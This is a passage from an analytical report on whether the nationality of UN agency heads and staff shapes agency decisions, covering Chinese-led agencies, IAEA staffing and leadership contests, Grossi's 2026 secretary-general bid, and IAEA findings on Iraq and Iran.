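Which countries gain has also changed. Leaders from high-income countries used to bring in more of their compatriots, but this effect weakened after 2010. For leaders from all other countries, it became statistically significant only after 2010. A change in what counts as legitimate hiring may explain this. Parizek and Stephen, in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (2021), studied 35 UN bodies between 1997 and 2015 and found that their staff had become more representative of the world's population, mainly at the expense of over-represented powerful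 states. A head from an under-represented country can defend hiring compatriots as correcting an imbalance, which a French or American head cannot do.

Countries friendly with the leader's country also benefit. Staff numbers rose for countries that vote with it in the UN General Assembly, even among pairs of countries that do not share a language, so the convenience of a common language is not the whole explanation. Countries in the same regional organisation gained too. A great power could therefore gain something by helping to elect a friendly third-country candidate, as the United States did with Daren Tang at WIPO, although we cannot infer from an average over many countries whether it did in his case.

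The researchers also looked for harm to the agencies, but the evidence is thin. Across 14 bodies, those whose professional staff came from fewer countries scored worse on performance. The scores came from five donor governments, including the United States, and a joint assessment network, so they partly reflect donors' preferences. The researchers call the result only suggestive because there were so few observations. It is also weak evidence about the effect of leaders. Adding Chinese staff to an agency with few of them makes the mix of nationalities more even, so by this measure it should, if anything, improve performance.

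### What changes in an agency's reports

Lam and Fung (2021), in *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations*, looked for gains beyond jobs by comparing the annual reports of 54 UN departments and agencies with Chinese official documents. They searched for phrases that the Chinese government coined, such as "Belt and Road Initiative", its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and for ordinary words that Chinese officials use in a special sense, such as "cooperation". Both were more common where nationals of China, or of states that vote like China, held more leadership posts.

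This correlation could arise without any influence from the leaders. A department that works on roads and ports in poor countries will write about the Belt and Road whoever leads it, and such a department also tends to attract candidates from countries friendly to China. The measure of leadership is broad too, since it includes judges, rapporteurs and military commanders as well as agency heads. Even if the leaders did add the wording, a phrase in an annual report changes little unless a programme or a budget follows it.

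Governments can also remove such wording. According to the Lowy Institute's *Mixed report card*, also by Fung and Lam, Chinese diplomats got phrases such as "win-win cooperation" into General Assembly resolutions from 2015, but their use declined after the United States and others began to object. Fung and Lam also found that China's voting in the Assembly had moved closer to that of poorer countries since 2015, while those countries had not moved towards China. A secretariat's own reports are harder to control than resolutions, because governments do not negotiate them line by line. Any gains in wording by Chinese-led or China-friendly agencies are therefore more likely to last in those reports.

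### The ITU under Zhao and Bogdan-Martin

Houlin Zhao ran the ITU for eight years, and critics have complained mostly about what he said. Journalists cited by Lam and Fung wrote that he "regularly celebrates China's growing presence in the telecoms and internet industries". A secretary-general controls his own speeches, so holding the post matters here, and praise for his home country's companies is hard to reconcile with the duty of neutrality. Decisions that the speeches changed are much harder to find. The secretary-general does not direct the ITU's bureaux or write its standards. The best-known Chinese initiative of those years, the "New IP" proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocols, went to committees of governments and companies.

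Zhao's critics also point to the Belt and Road. Various UN agencies signed memoranda with China in support of the programme, which made Xi Jinping's signature policy appear to have UN approval. The Lowy Institute lists such links, along with restricting Taiwan's diplomatic space, among the services that Beijing expects of Chinese heads. To show that the head made the difference, critics would need evidence that Chinese-led agencies signed earlier, or on more generous terms, than others. The head may not have mattered, because an agency with a small budget has its own motive to sign up to a rich member's programme, whatever the nationality of its head, and few of its members would object. Chinese officials also claim the support of António Guterres, the Portuguese UN secretary-general, for another of Xi's programmes, the Global Development Initiative.

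Heads from other countries have done similar things. José Graziano, a Brazilian who led the FAO before Qu, promoted Brazil's "Zero Hunger" strategy and brought Brazilian experts into the agency's work. Few people called it capture, presumably because reducing hunger is the FAO's purpose. Connecting poor countries to telecommunications is likewise the ITU's purpose, so a Belt and Road agreement on cables or networks could fall well within its mandate. The ITU would depart from that mandate if, for example, it recommended Chinese equipment that its own technical advice didn't support.

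The best available test of whether Bogdan-Martin's leadership of the ITU helped the United States is the choice of host for the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference. Any government would value hosting it, and the United States bid to do so, but the conference went to Shanghai even though an American led the ITU. She may still have helped the United States in matters within her control, such as appointments or the drafting of reports.

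### ICAO under Fang Liu

The allegations are more serious at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets technical rules for air travel. Fang Liu of China became its secretary-general in 2015.

Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO meetings is the best-known case. Schaefer (2019), in *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gave it as an example of Chinese nationals abusing their authority. He pointed out that ICAO rejected Taiwan's efforts to attend while a Chinese national was in charge, although Taiwan is a major hub for air traffic. The example lacks a comparison with what another head would have done. In 1971, two thirds of the voting members of the UN General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as the only legitimate representative of China,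 and most governments have since refused to treat Taiwan as a state. That vote did not settle whether Taiwanese officials could attend a technical meeting as guests, so a head might have had some discretion. But a secretary-general of any nationality who invited them would have faced a protest from China and received little support from other members.

One could test the claim by comparing the answers Taiwan received before, during and after Liu's term. But Taiwan elected a government in 2016 that Beijing distrusted, so China's position hardened shortly after Liu took office. If ICAO's answers changed then, either Liu's appointment or the change in Chinese policy could explain it.

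Liu's handling of a cyberattack is a more likely example of capture. In 2016, hackers broke into ICAO's systems, and investigators linked them to Emissary Panda, a group affiliated with China. The US congressional Select Committee's *Inside China's Strategy to Reshape the United Nations* (2026) reports that members of ICAO's computer team concealed the source, scale and impact of the attack. It also says that others accused Liu of postponing investigations into the team, and that neither she nor the team faced immediate consequences. The Heritage Foundation's *Personnel Is Power* claims that Liu herself concealed the breach.

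In this case the member governments would not have produced the same result on their own, because they could not demand action on facts that the secretariat had not given them, and a secretary-general controls internal investigations. The evidence about Liu's motive is weaker. Heads of organisations often play down a breach that embarrasses them, and Liu might have done the same if the hackers had been Russian or North Korean. To show that she favoured China, an investigator would need evidence such as contacts with Chinese officials about the case, or a quicker response to a comparable attack from elsewhere. The committee notes that the head of the computer team later faced US charges over an alleged scheme to sell Chinese drones to Libyan militants. Those charges raise questions about him, but they concern a different matter and do not show what Liu knew or wanted.

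The Heritage Foundation also claims that in 2019 Liu advanced new air routes that Beijing wanted, in violation of ICAO's procedures. This could be the easiest allegation to check, because written procedures give a standard for judging her conduct. Her effect on the decision would still depend on whether ICAO's member governments had approved the routes, or would have approved them if she had followed the rules.

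### The FAO under Qu Dongyu

Qu's election drew more attention than most of what he has done since. The main charge about his conduct in office is that he asked to postpone a review of his own reforms until 2024. The Joint Inspection Unit, the oversight office whose inspectors criticised the ITU's structure, had already begun the review. The inspectors suspended their work, and by the time it could resume he was well into his second term. The Select Committee presents this as an example of China exploiting its influence over the UN.

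The review was delayed at Qu's request, but it is hard to see what China gained. Qu was the obvious beneficiary, because the review concerned how he was running the FAO and the delay spared him a possibly critical report before his re-election. An American or Brazilian director general with controversial reforms would have had the same incentive. The inspectors also agreed to wait, and the FAO's members could have insisted that they go ahead.

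The committee also mentions that Qu joined the Chinese Communist Party in 1986. His membership ties him to the government but is weak evidence about his conduct, because one would expect a Chinese vice-minister to be a party member. Stronger evidence would be a decision on pesticides, fisheries or food standards that went in China's favour against the advice of the FAO's own specialists. The case against Qu is based on his campaign and this postponement, and neither involves such a decision.

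### Where an official admitted it

The clearest case is that of Wu Hongbo, who was appointed, not elected, to head the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The department is part of the UN secretariat and organises conferences and economic research. Chinese nationals have led it since 2007. In 2017, Wu had the Uyghur activist Dolkun Isa, an invited delegate, removed from a UN forum. When a lower-ranking colleague complained that this violated free speech, Wu used his seniority to silence him, according to Schaefer. Wu later described the episode on Chinese state television and said, "We have to strongly defend the motherland's interests."

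All three parts of the argument hold here. Wu's post gave him authority over the event, he explained why he acted, and an invited person had to leave the building as a result. Member governments had not voted for this. But the decision was small and needed only one order to the security staff. Officials probably find it easiest to favour their home country in decisions like this, where nobody else has to agree.

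Money can make an official's nationality less important, as it did in the same department. China finances a UN Peace and Development Trust Fund, to which it had committed $200 million by 2016. The committee that chooses the projects consists mainly of Chinese officials: the head of Wu's former department, China's ambassador to the UN and two senior officials from Chinese ministries. More than a third of the projects approved since 2018 in the fund's development branch mention the Belt and Road in their titles. China would probably have got much the same projects if a Norwegian had headed the department, because it paid for the fund and held the other seats. The arrangement is public, so other governments could have objected to it.

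### Capture or a mixed report card

American critics treat these cases as parts of one campaign. Schaefer (2022), in *Countering China's U.N. Influence*, called China's growing influence in the UN a serious threat to US interests. The Select Committee concluded that China captures key bodies by placing its nationals in critical posts. The Lowy Institute examined much of the same record and concluded that China's efforts had produced mixed results.

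Critics point out that Chinese nationals led four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies at once. The other side starts from a Lowy Institute count of 482 appointments to executive posts across the UN system between 1971 and September 2022, of which China got 15. Among the permanent members of the Security Council and the countries that would like to join them, only Russia did as badly. Both counts favour the side that uses them. The Lowy period includes decades when China hardly took part in the UN, and the agency count leaves out the senior jobs in New York where Western governments are strongest.

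China did not keep its four headships either. By 2022 Chinese nationals led two agencies, the FAO and the ITU, and the Select Committee's list of senior Chinese officials, with data to May 2025, includes only one agency head, Qu. China had won some of the earlier headships where other countries had lost interest. The United States and Australia, for example, left the UN's industrial development agency in the late 1990s, and a Chinese national ran it from 2013 to 2021. Brookings (2020) found that Washington seemed more inclined to leave the UN system than to compete for what it valued there.

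Most of the growth in Chinese staff at the UN matches the growth in total UN staff. The Select Committee reports that the number of Chinese nationals working for the UN and its agencies rose by 187% between 2005 and 2023, from 579 to 1,664, while total UN staff grew by 131%. If Chinese numbers had grown at the same rate as the total, there would have been about 1,340 Chinese staff in 2023, so only about 325 of the roughly 1,085 additional staff reflect a rise in China's share. In 2017, the year after a period with four Chinese heads, France still had almost four times as many nationals in the UN system as China, though its population was about a twentieth of China's. Parizek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, found that China's share of UN professional staff stayed at about 1.8% from 1997 to 2015. By 2019 China was paying 12% of the UN's regular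 budget.

Western countries have held on to senior posts for much longer. In a count of the 80 or so most senior jobs in the UN Secretariat in New York from 1947 to 2007, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland had the most relative to their populations. Spending on diplomacy predicted a country's success in winning these posts better than its wealth, military budget or foreign aid. The American share fell from the 1960s, but other rich democracies made up the difference. The share held by Western Europe and countries such as Canada and Australia rose from 41% in 1965 to 45% in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%.

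Some senior UN posts have stayed with one country for years. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance over UN Senior Appointments*, six French nationals in a row have run UN peacekeeping since 1997, and Americans have run political affairs since 2007. The five permanent members of the Security Council received more than 20% of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022. Lynch (2024), in *The UN's big power job monopoly*, adds that more than half of those went to Americans and a quarter to Britons.

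French nationals have long led UN peacekeeping, but that alone does not show that France has captured it. Showing capture would require finding decisions on peacekeeping missions that favored France against the wishes of the Security Council, where France already has influence through its own seat and veto. The same standard should apply to China. A government's long hold on a post shows that it values the post, but the reason may be that giving it up would look like a defeat.

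Critics have a better argument for treating China differently, based on what a government can do to its own nationals. Schaefer argues that Western officials often act against their governments' wishes because they have little to fear from those governments, whereas authoritarian states press their nationals to serve the state. He cites Soviet citizens at the UN, who received specific instructions and had to report to the KGB, the Soviet security service. By contrast, Lynch reports that Guterres chose Martin Griffiths, a Briton who ran the UN's humanitarian work until 2024, over the British government's own nominees, and that Griffiths said he was very pleased not to have had the government's support.

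The most alarming Chinese example comes from Interpol, the international police organisation, which is outside the UN system. The Chinese authorities arrested its president, Meng Hongwei, in 2018 and accused him of abuse of power and of refusing to follow party decisions. Other Chinese officials abroad will have noticed, whether or not the charges were true. Fear of this kind makes a Chinese head more likely to favour Beijing when asked, and it deserves more weight than party membership or patriotic speeches. But the case does not show how often Beijing asks or how many decisions a head could change alone. Of the Chinese officials discussed here, only Wu has said publicly that he put his country first.

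## How are posts at the IAEA divided among nations, and has the division bent its findings?

At most UN agencies, nobody can later check whether a head's nationality changed a decision. The IAEA is a partial exception because its most important reports are judgements about facts. Its director general reports whether a country is hiding nuclear work, and a later inspection or invasion sometimes shows whether the report was right. Every two years the agency also reports how many professionals of each nationality it employs, and at what grade.

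### Competence first, then money and geography

Article VII.D of the IAEA statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring. Subject to that, the director general must give due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. These two aims conflict, because a few rich members pay most of the budget and most members pay very little. The statute sets no weights or quotas, so the director general has wide discretion. In its resolutions, the General Conference pushes for more staff from developing countries and from members with few or no nationals in the secretariat, particularly in senior posts.

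According to IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff on 1 June 2025, from 108 of its 180 member states. Regular staff are paid from the regular budget and have contracts of at least a year. The total was 79 lower than in the 2021 report of the same title, and budget constraints had delayed some recruitment.

| | June 2021 | June 2025 |
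|---|---|---|
| All regular professional staff | 1,215 | 1,136 |
| United States | 122 (10.0%) | 98 (8.6%) |
| France | 78 (6.4%) | 69 (6.1%) |
| Austria | 58 (4.8%) | 62 (5.5%) |
| United Kingdom | 75 (6.2%) | 61 (5.4%) |
| Russia | 49 (4.0%) | 44 (3.9%) |
| China | 30 (2.5%) | 39 (3.4%) |
| North America: posts short of its target | 2 | 31 |
| Far East: posts short of its target | 47 | 52 |

Austria probably ranks high because the agency's headquarters are in Vienna. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council together had 311 of the staff, or 27%.

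The secretariat compares each region's staff with its share of the regular budget, and in 2025 only the Far East and North America fell short. The targets are lower than they would be if they were strictly proportional to contributions. North America's staff plus the posts it was short come to about 14% of the total, but the United States alone pays about a quarter of the regular budget. Contributions evidently determine only part of the target, which is consistent with the statute's additional aim of recruiting from a wide range of countries. If posts were strictly proportional to contributions, the United States would have had about 280 professionals in 2025 instead of 98.

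North America's shortfall grew because the number of Americans on the staff fell by 24 and the number of Canadians by 17 over four years. The region's share of staff fell from 15.1% in 2017 to 11.0% in 2025. The Far East's share rose from 7.1% to 8.0% between 2021 and 2025, but its shortfall also rose, so its dues must have grown faster than its staff. Developing countries gained the most, as their nationals rose from 28.7% of the staff in 2019 to 34.9% in 2025.

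These figures don't show why Americans became scarcer. Some retired, others may have found better-paid work in a reviving nuclear industry, and the agency may have passed over some applicants. The secretariat became more willing to hire from unrepresented and under-represented members. It offered jobs to 41.2% of the recommended candidates from these countries in the two years to June 2025, up from 21.1% in the two years before.

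Rafael Grossi, an Argentine, has been director general since December 2019. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of Argentines at the agency rose from 13 to 18 while the total fell. A similar gain for leaders' compatriots has been found across 25 UN bodies. But over the same years the number of Egyptians rose from 12 to 18 and Japanese from 15 to 21, though neither country had a national in charge. Numbers this small can change for many reasons, so the increase in Argentines may not be due to Grossi's leadership.

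### Places outside the regular posts

A government can also get its people into the secretariat without winning a regular post. Consultants are the largest such group in the published figures. The regular budget paid for 280 of them in June 2025, about one for every four regular staff. India supplied 23, Austria 20, the United Kingdom 16, the United States 12, China 11 and Russia 8. The agency has tightened consultants' contracts to prevent conflicts of interest, and the General Conference has told the director general to keep publishing consultants' nationalities.

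Some governments pay for their own early-career specialists to work at the IAEA as junior professional officers. By 2025, sixteen member states had arrangements to send them, including the United States, Russia and China. There had been twelve in 2021, before Australia, Saudi Arabia, Spain and the United Kingdom joined. Governments funded 57 of these officers in the two years to June 2025. A few years at the agency make a young specialist a stronger candidate for a regular post.

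Cost-free experts are usually more senior. A member government pays a specialist to work in the secretariat, often on a problem for which the agency lacks money or skills, such as analysing satellite images or building new monitoring equipment. The government gets some say over which work goes ahead, because it chooses which requests to fund.

The staffing tables leave out cost-free experts. Each government can look up its own nationals on a members' portal, which also has general information on junior officers, cost-free experts and interns. The public therefore gets a detailed count of the people whom all members pay for, but much less information about those who depend on a single government. Detecting capture requires more detail about the second group, as the trouble over seconded staff at UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s, showed.

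### A deputy's post that usually goes to Russia

Six deputy directors general, each in charge of a department, work directly under Grossi. In June 2025 they came from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Four years earlier there were five deputies, none of them American.

The safeguards department, which employs the inspectors, matters most to countries under investigation. No one from the five permanent members of the Security Council has led it in recent decades. Between 1999 and 2025 its heads came from Belgium, Finland and Italy. All three countries belong to the European Union, and three European governments have led the diplomatic pressure on Iran, so Iran has reason to doubt that these were neutral choices, though Western governments may regard them as such.

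Világgazdaság's *Zelenszkij ettől padlót fog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a Soviet or Russian official has led the nuclear energy department, which helps countries plan and run power reactors, almost continuously since the agency's founding. The previous head, Mikhail Chudakov, left in September 2026 after a scandal over his remarks about women and minorities. In November Grossi chose another Russian, Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator, Rostekhnadzor.

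Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in February 2023 for helping to legitimise Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and extend Russian regulation over it. Russian forces have occupied the plant, Europe's largest, since 2022. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the choice unacceptable and said the issue was responsibility, not nationality. The Kyiv Independent's *'Normal staffing issue'* reports that an EU spokesperson also regretted the appointment, and that Grossi answered that he was filling a position another Russian had held without public outcry. According to La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026), he had earlier argued that the decision was a staffing matter within a director general's powers.

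Grossi's defence is good on law and custom, and it explains why he would choose a Russian. It does not explain why he chose this one, since Russia has plenty of nuclear engineers who had no part in taking over a Ukrainian plant. The agency's governing organs have repeatedly called for the plant's return to Ukrainian control, so the choice conflicts with the spirit of its members' collective instructions even if it breaks no rule. The practical effect is probably modest because a different department handles nuclear safety, although a deputy does sit in on senior discussions.

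The custom also fits awkwardly with Article VII.D. The deputy for nuclear energy has nearly always been a Soviet or a Russian, so competence can hardly have been the only criterion. Great powers seem to treat some deputy posts as theirs, and a director general who gave one to another country's candidate would have to explain why to a government that sits permanently on the Board.

### How the Board chooses a director general

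The 35-member Board appoints the director general for four years, subject to the General Conference's approval. By its own practice, the Board looks for a two-thirds majority. If everyone votes, a candidate needs 24 votes, and 12 governments can block the appointment. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have Board seats but no veto. The Conference has never refused the Board's choice, so governments contest the appointment in the Board.

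Only one director general has come from a great power. Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman from New York who had chaired the US Congress's committee on atomic energy, took the post in 1957, although many delegates had expected someone from a neutral country. When he left after one term, the Soviet Union opposed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish physicist, and argued for a candidate from Asia or Africa. Eklund won in 1961 and stayed for 20 years, and Moscow later supported him. His successors were Hans Blix of Sweden, Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, Yukiya Amano of Japan and Grossi.

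Since Cole, the great powers have argued about which third-country national should hold the post. The Bush administration's attempt to remove ElBaradei is the best-documented case. He had contradicted American claims about Iraq and was, in the administration's view, too soft on Iran. When he sought a third term, the administration argued that heads of international agencies should serve only two. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had listened to his phone calls with Iranian diplomats, hoping to find something they could use against him. The administration also looked for a rival candidate, but Alexander Downer, the Australian foreign minister, declined to stand, and nobody else came forward. The United States dropped its objection in June 2005, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize four months later.

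The United States paid a quarter of the IAEA's budget and had the most nationals on its staff, but it could not remove an incumbent whom other governments wanted to keep. A government can also influence a director general without removing him. If he learns that a great power has been listening to his calls, he may become more careful, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

Amano's election in 2009 was much closer. Western governments mostly backed him, while many developing countries preferred Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa. The Board failed to agree in March, reopened nominations and voted again in July. On the sixth ballot Amano got 23 votes in favour and 11 against, with one abstention, and one more vote against him would have stopped him.

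A cable that the American mission in Vienna sent that October, later published by WikiLeaks, made the result look worse. According to the cable, Amano said he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. This is evidence of his sympathies before he took office, but it is a diplomat's summary of a private conversation, written for superiors who would have been glad to hear it.

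Amano died in office in July 2019, and the Board made his chief coordinator, Cornel Feruta of Romania, acting head. In October the Board chose Grossi, Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and a former senior IAEA official. He received 24 votes, the minimum needed to win, against 10 for Feruta. Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso and Marta Žiaková of Slovakia had already dropped out. The General Conference approved Grossi in December, between four and five months after Amano's death.

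### Grossi's campaign for the UN

Grossi is now running to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general on 1 January 2027. A candidate needs nine of the 15 votes on the Security Council and, unlike at the IAEA, any of the five permanent members can veto. The Council tests opinion in secret straw polls, in which members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The permanent members sometimes use ballots of a different colour, so candidates learn how many vetoes they face but not whose.

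Grossi looked like a serious contender at first, but his position later weakened. In the seventh poll, on 30 October 2026, he came second with nine votes for and four against, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). La Nación reported the same score for the eighth. Reuters' *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026) reported three votes against him in the ninth, on 20 November, apparently all from veto powers. In the tenth, on 30 November, he had seven votes for and eight against. JNS's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* reported that two permanent members supported him and three opposed him.

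Most commentary assumes that China and Russia are among the opponents of Grossi's bid to become UN secretary-general. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) cited analysts who thought neither would back a candidate so close to Washington. He is running on a programme of UN reform that observers see as favourable to Donald Trump and Argentine president Javier Milei. Albeu, an Albanian news site that adds little reporting of its own, relayed reports that China had reservations about his American ties and would probably support the front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica. It also said his diplomacy in Ukraine had annoyed Moscow, which thinks it goes beyond his job. In August 2026 Sputnik Serbia, a Russian state outlet, quoted foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova accusing him of "ostrich tactics" over the war. Iran accuses him of partisanship, but it has no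 seat on the Security Council.

The count doesn't fit a simple East-West split. If China and Russia both voted against Grossi in the tenth poll, so did at least one of the United States, Britain and France. Washington may not have voted for him, though analysts describe him as closely aligned with it. According to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026), American media had reported in October that Washington opposed all seven candidates then in the race, and the American ambassador refused to comment. Britain has its own dispute with Milei over the Falkland Islands.

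Greenpeace linked the Ferapontov appointment to Grossi's candidacy. It wrote to the Board about Russia's "possible leverage" over Grossi, who needs Russian consent for his next job. Russia would have had some leverage over any candidate in that position, whatever Grossi's reasons for choosing Ferapontov. There is no sign in the votes that Grossi gained from the appointment. Three permanent members opposed him two days after the dispute became public, and three opposed him ten days later. The fall in his overall support might reflect the dispute or the rise of Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, who entered the race late.

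Grossi's conflict of interest remains even if he loses. No single power can veto an IAEA director general, but each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for UN secretary-general. A director general who runs for that job therefore gives them a hold over his office that the agency's rules do not. A report that pleases Washington may lose him Moscow's support, so he has an incentive to avoid offending any of the five, which he could do by softening or delaying an awkward finding. Nobody has shown that Grossi has done so. The straw polls took place during the agency's work on Ukraine and Iran, so an investigator would now have reason to look at the timing and wording of those reports.

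By early December Grossi's chances of becoming secretary-general were poor. In ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, said that most diplomats were focusing on Grynspan and Nusseibeh, while the American ambassador talked of contingency plans if nobody won by 31 December. If Grossi stays in Vienna, his second term runs until December 2027. The statute sets no limit on terms, so he could seek a third, though after this campaign his opponents could plausibly find the 12 votes needed to block him. If he did win in New York, the Board would have to find a successor almost a year early, probably with an acting head for some months, as in 2019.

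### When the agency contradicted its largest funder

The IAEA's reports on Iraq in 2003 are the strongest evidence that a great power does not control the agency's findings. The Bush administration claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Its evidence included Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which the administration said were for uranium centrifuges, and documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger.

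ElBaradei's inspectors checked these claims in Iraq, and by 7 March 2003 they had carried out more than 200 inspections at 141 sites. He told the Security Council that day that the Niger documents were not authentic, that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and that his team had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

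An agency under American control would have reported something else, or at least said less. But ElBaradei had advantages that a future director general may lack. His inspectors had access to the sites, so they did not depend on American intelligence. Several members of the Security Council, including France, Russia and Germany, opposed the war and welcomed his conclusion, which gave him political cover. The case shows that Washington did not control the agency, even on a matter it cared about a great deal, but it does not show whether ElBaradei would have stood as firm against all five permanent members at once.

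The agency's earlier failure in Iraq is a warning against reading bias into mistakes. In the 1980s Iraq built a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and reported nothing wrong. The rules of the time largely confined inspectors to material that Iraq had declared, and their nationality had little to do with the failure.

### One file, two directors general

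A change of director general did coincide with a change in how the agency reported on Iran. In 2009 France and Israel complained that ElBaradei was holding back material on Iran's suspected weapons work, and the secretariat denied doing so. In November 2011 his successor, Amano, published a detailed annex on the subject. It described the information as credible overall and drew on more than ten member states as well as the agency's own work.

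The annex could look like the service to Washington promised in the leaked cable, since the director general controls what goes into such a report and Amano's predecessor, ElBaradei, had been more reluctant to publish. But more information had come in over the intervening two years. It is also unclear which man departed from the mandate. The statute requires a director general to pass on inspectors' reports of non-compliance, but it doesn't say how much unproven intelligence belongs in a public document. ElBaradei had good reason to be cautious after the forged Niger papers, and Amano had good reason to think that the Board should see what he had.

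Amano's later record fits less well with the accusation that he followed Washington on every key decision. After the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions, his inspectors reported quarter after quarter that Iran's enriched uranium was below the agreed ceiling. They went on reporting this after Donald Trump, who called the deal a disaster, took the United States out of it in 2018.

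### Iran's charges in 2025

Iran's case against Grossi centres on a few weeks in 2025. On 31 May he sent the Board a report concluding that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites on 22 June.

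Iranian officials said that Grossi's report was political, relied on Israeli intelligence, and gave the attackers a pretext. The order of events makes the charge easy to understand, but it does not show whether Grossi slanted the report.

The Board had ordered the report in a November 2024 resolution, which asked for a comprehensive assessment by the following spring. Britain, France, Germany and the United States proposed the resolution, and China and Russia voted against it. Whatever the four governments' motives, Grossi was following the Board's instructions when he produced the report on that schedule, so a complaint about the timing is mostly a complaint about the Board's majority.

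The contents of the findings are a better test of bias. Israel stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018 and publicly pointed to one of the suspect sites, so Israeli intelligence shaped where inspectors looked. The inspectors then took their own samples and found particles of processed uranium. A lead from an interested government can still produce a reliable finding if the agency checks it independently, which it could partly do here. The claim about a wider programme more than 20 years earlier rested more on documents and inference, so it is more open to challenge.

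The report also included a finding in Iran's favour, that the agency had no credible indication of a continuing undeclared programme of the earlier kind. Grossi repeated the point in interviews after the Israeli attack, saying that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, replied that this came too late and that the report had obscured it. His objection is about emphasis, and it is the hardest one to test. Everybody could read the finding on 31 May, but a director general decides what to stress in public, and the headlines then were about Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

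Bias might also show in how the agency treated similar conduct in different countries. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. ElBaradei reported this as a matter of serious concern, but the Board made no formal finding of non-compliance. A year later the Board formally found Iran non-compliant, with 12 members abstaining. The cases differ, since South Korea disclosed the work itself and Iran had hidden a far larger effort for 18 years. Still, a strict reading of the rules would have led to a finding in both. The secretariat reported the facts in both cases, and the leniency came from the governments on the Board, many of them American allies.

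Iran also complains, correctly, that nobody inspects Israel's nuclear arsenal. But Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency, whoever staffs it, has no right to search the country for undeclared work.

The IAEA's 2003 findings on Iraq could later be checked independently, and they provide at least one clear counterexample to the charge that Washington dictates the agency's findings. Its 2025 findings on Iran have not been independently checked, so the charge of bias there remains unproven.

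### Inspectors whom the inspected state can refuse

A country under inspection has a say over who inspects it. After the Board approves an IAEA official as an inspector, the director general sends the country the official's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the country has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can also withdraw its acceptance later, without having to show that the inspector did anything wrong. The director general then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, he can refer the matter to the Board.

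The Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, speeds up the process. Once the agency notifies a country that the Board has approved an inspector, the country is taken to have consented if it does not object within three months. Iran stopped implementing the protocol in February 2021, so the older procedure applies there.

The rule is reasonable, because inspectors see sensitive sites and a government may fear that one of them works for a hostile intelligence service. But it also means that the mix of nationalities on the staff in Vienna is a poor guide to who enters a plant. Americans are the largest nationality at the agency, yet Iran has kept them out of its inspections. In May 2025 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran would consider accepting American inspectors if talks with Washington succeeded.

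Iran has retaliated by refusing inspectors. It barred 38 in January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions, and two more in 2010, whom it accused of false reporting. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists, days after Western governments criticised it at the Board. Iranian officials said the specialists were French and German. Grossi, the agency's director general, said they made up about a third of the core group working on Iran. He called the step "disproportionate and unprecedented", although he accepted that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

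Experienced inspectors are difficult to replace. An inspector who has visited the same centrifuge halls for years notices a moved pipe or a changed explanation that a newcomer with the same degree would miss. Losing that experience makes the inspectors less sure of what they are seeing, so an agency that hesitates to report what it cannot establish will report less, though the loss doesn't push its reports towards a particular conclusion.

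Iran therefore affected inspections more by refusing individual inspectors than it could have through its seven nationals on the staff. It also had an obvious interest in the result, and someone relying on the usual arguments about great powers and top jobs would have missed this. The only formal remedy was to refer the refusals to the Board, and Board members who thought the agency was biased against Iran were unlikely to treat the loss of French and German inspectors as an emergency.

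## Who runs standards committees, and does holding the chair decide the standard?

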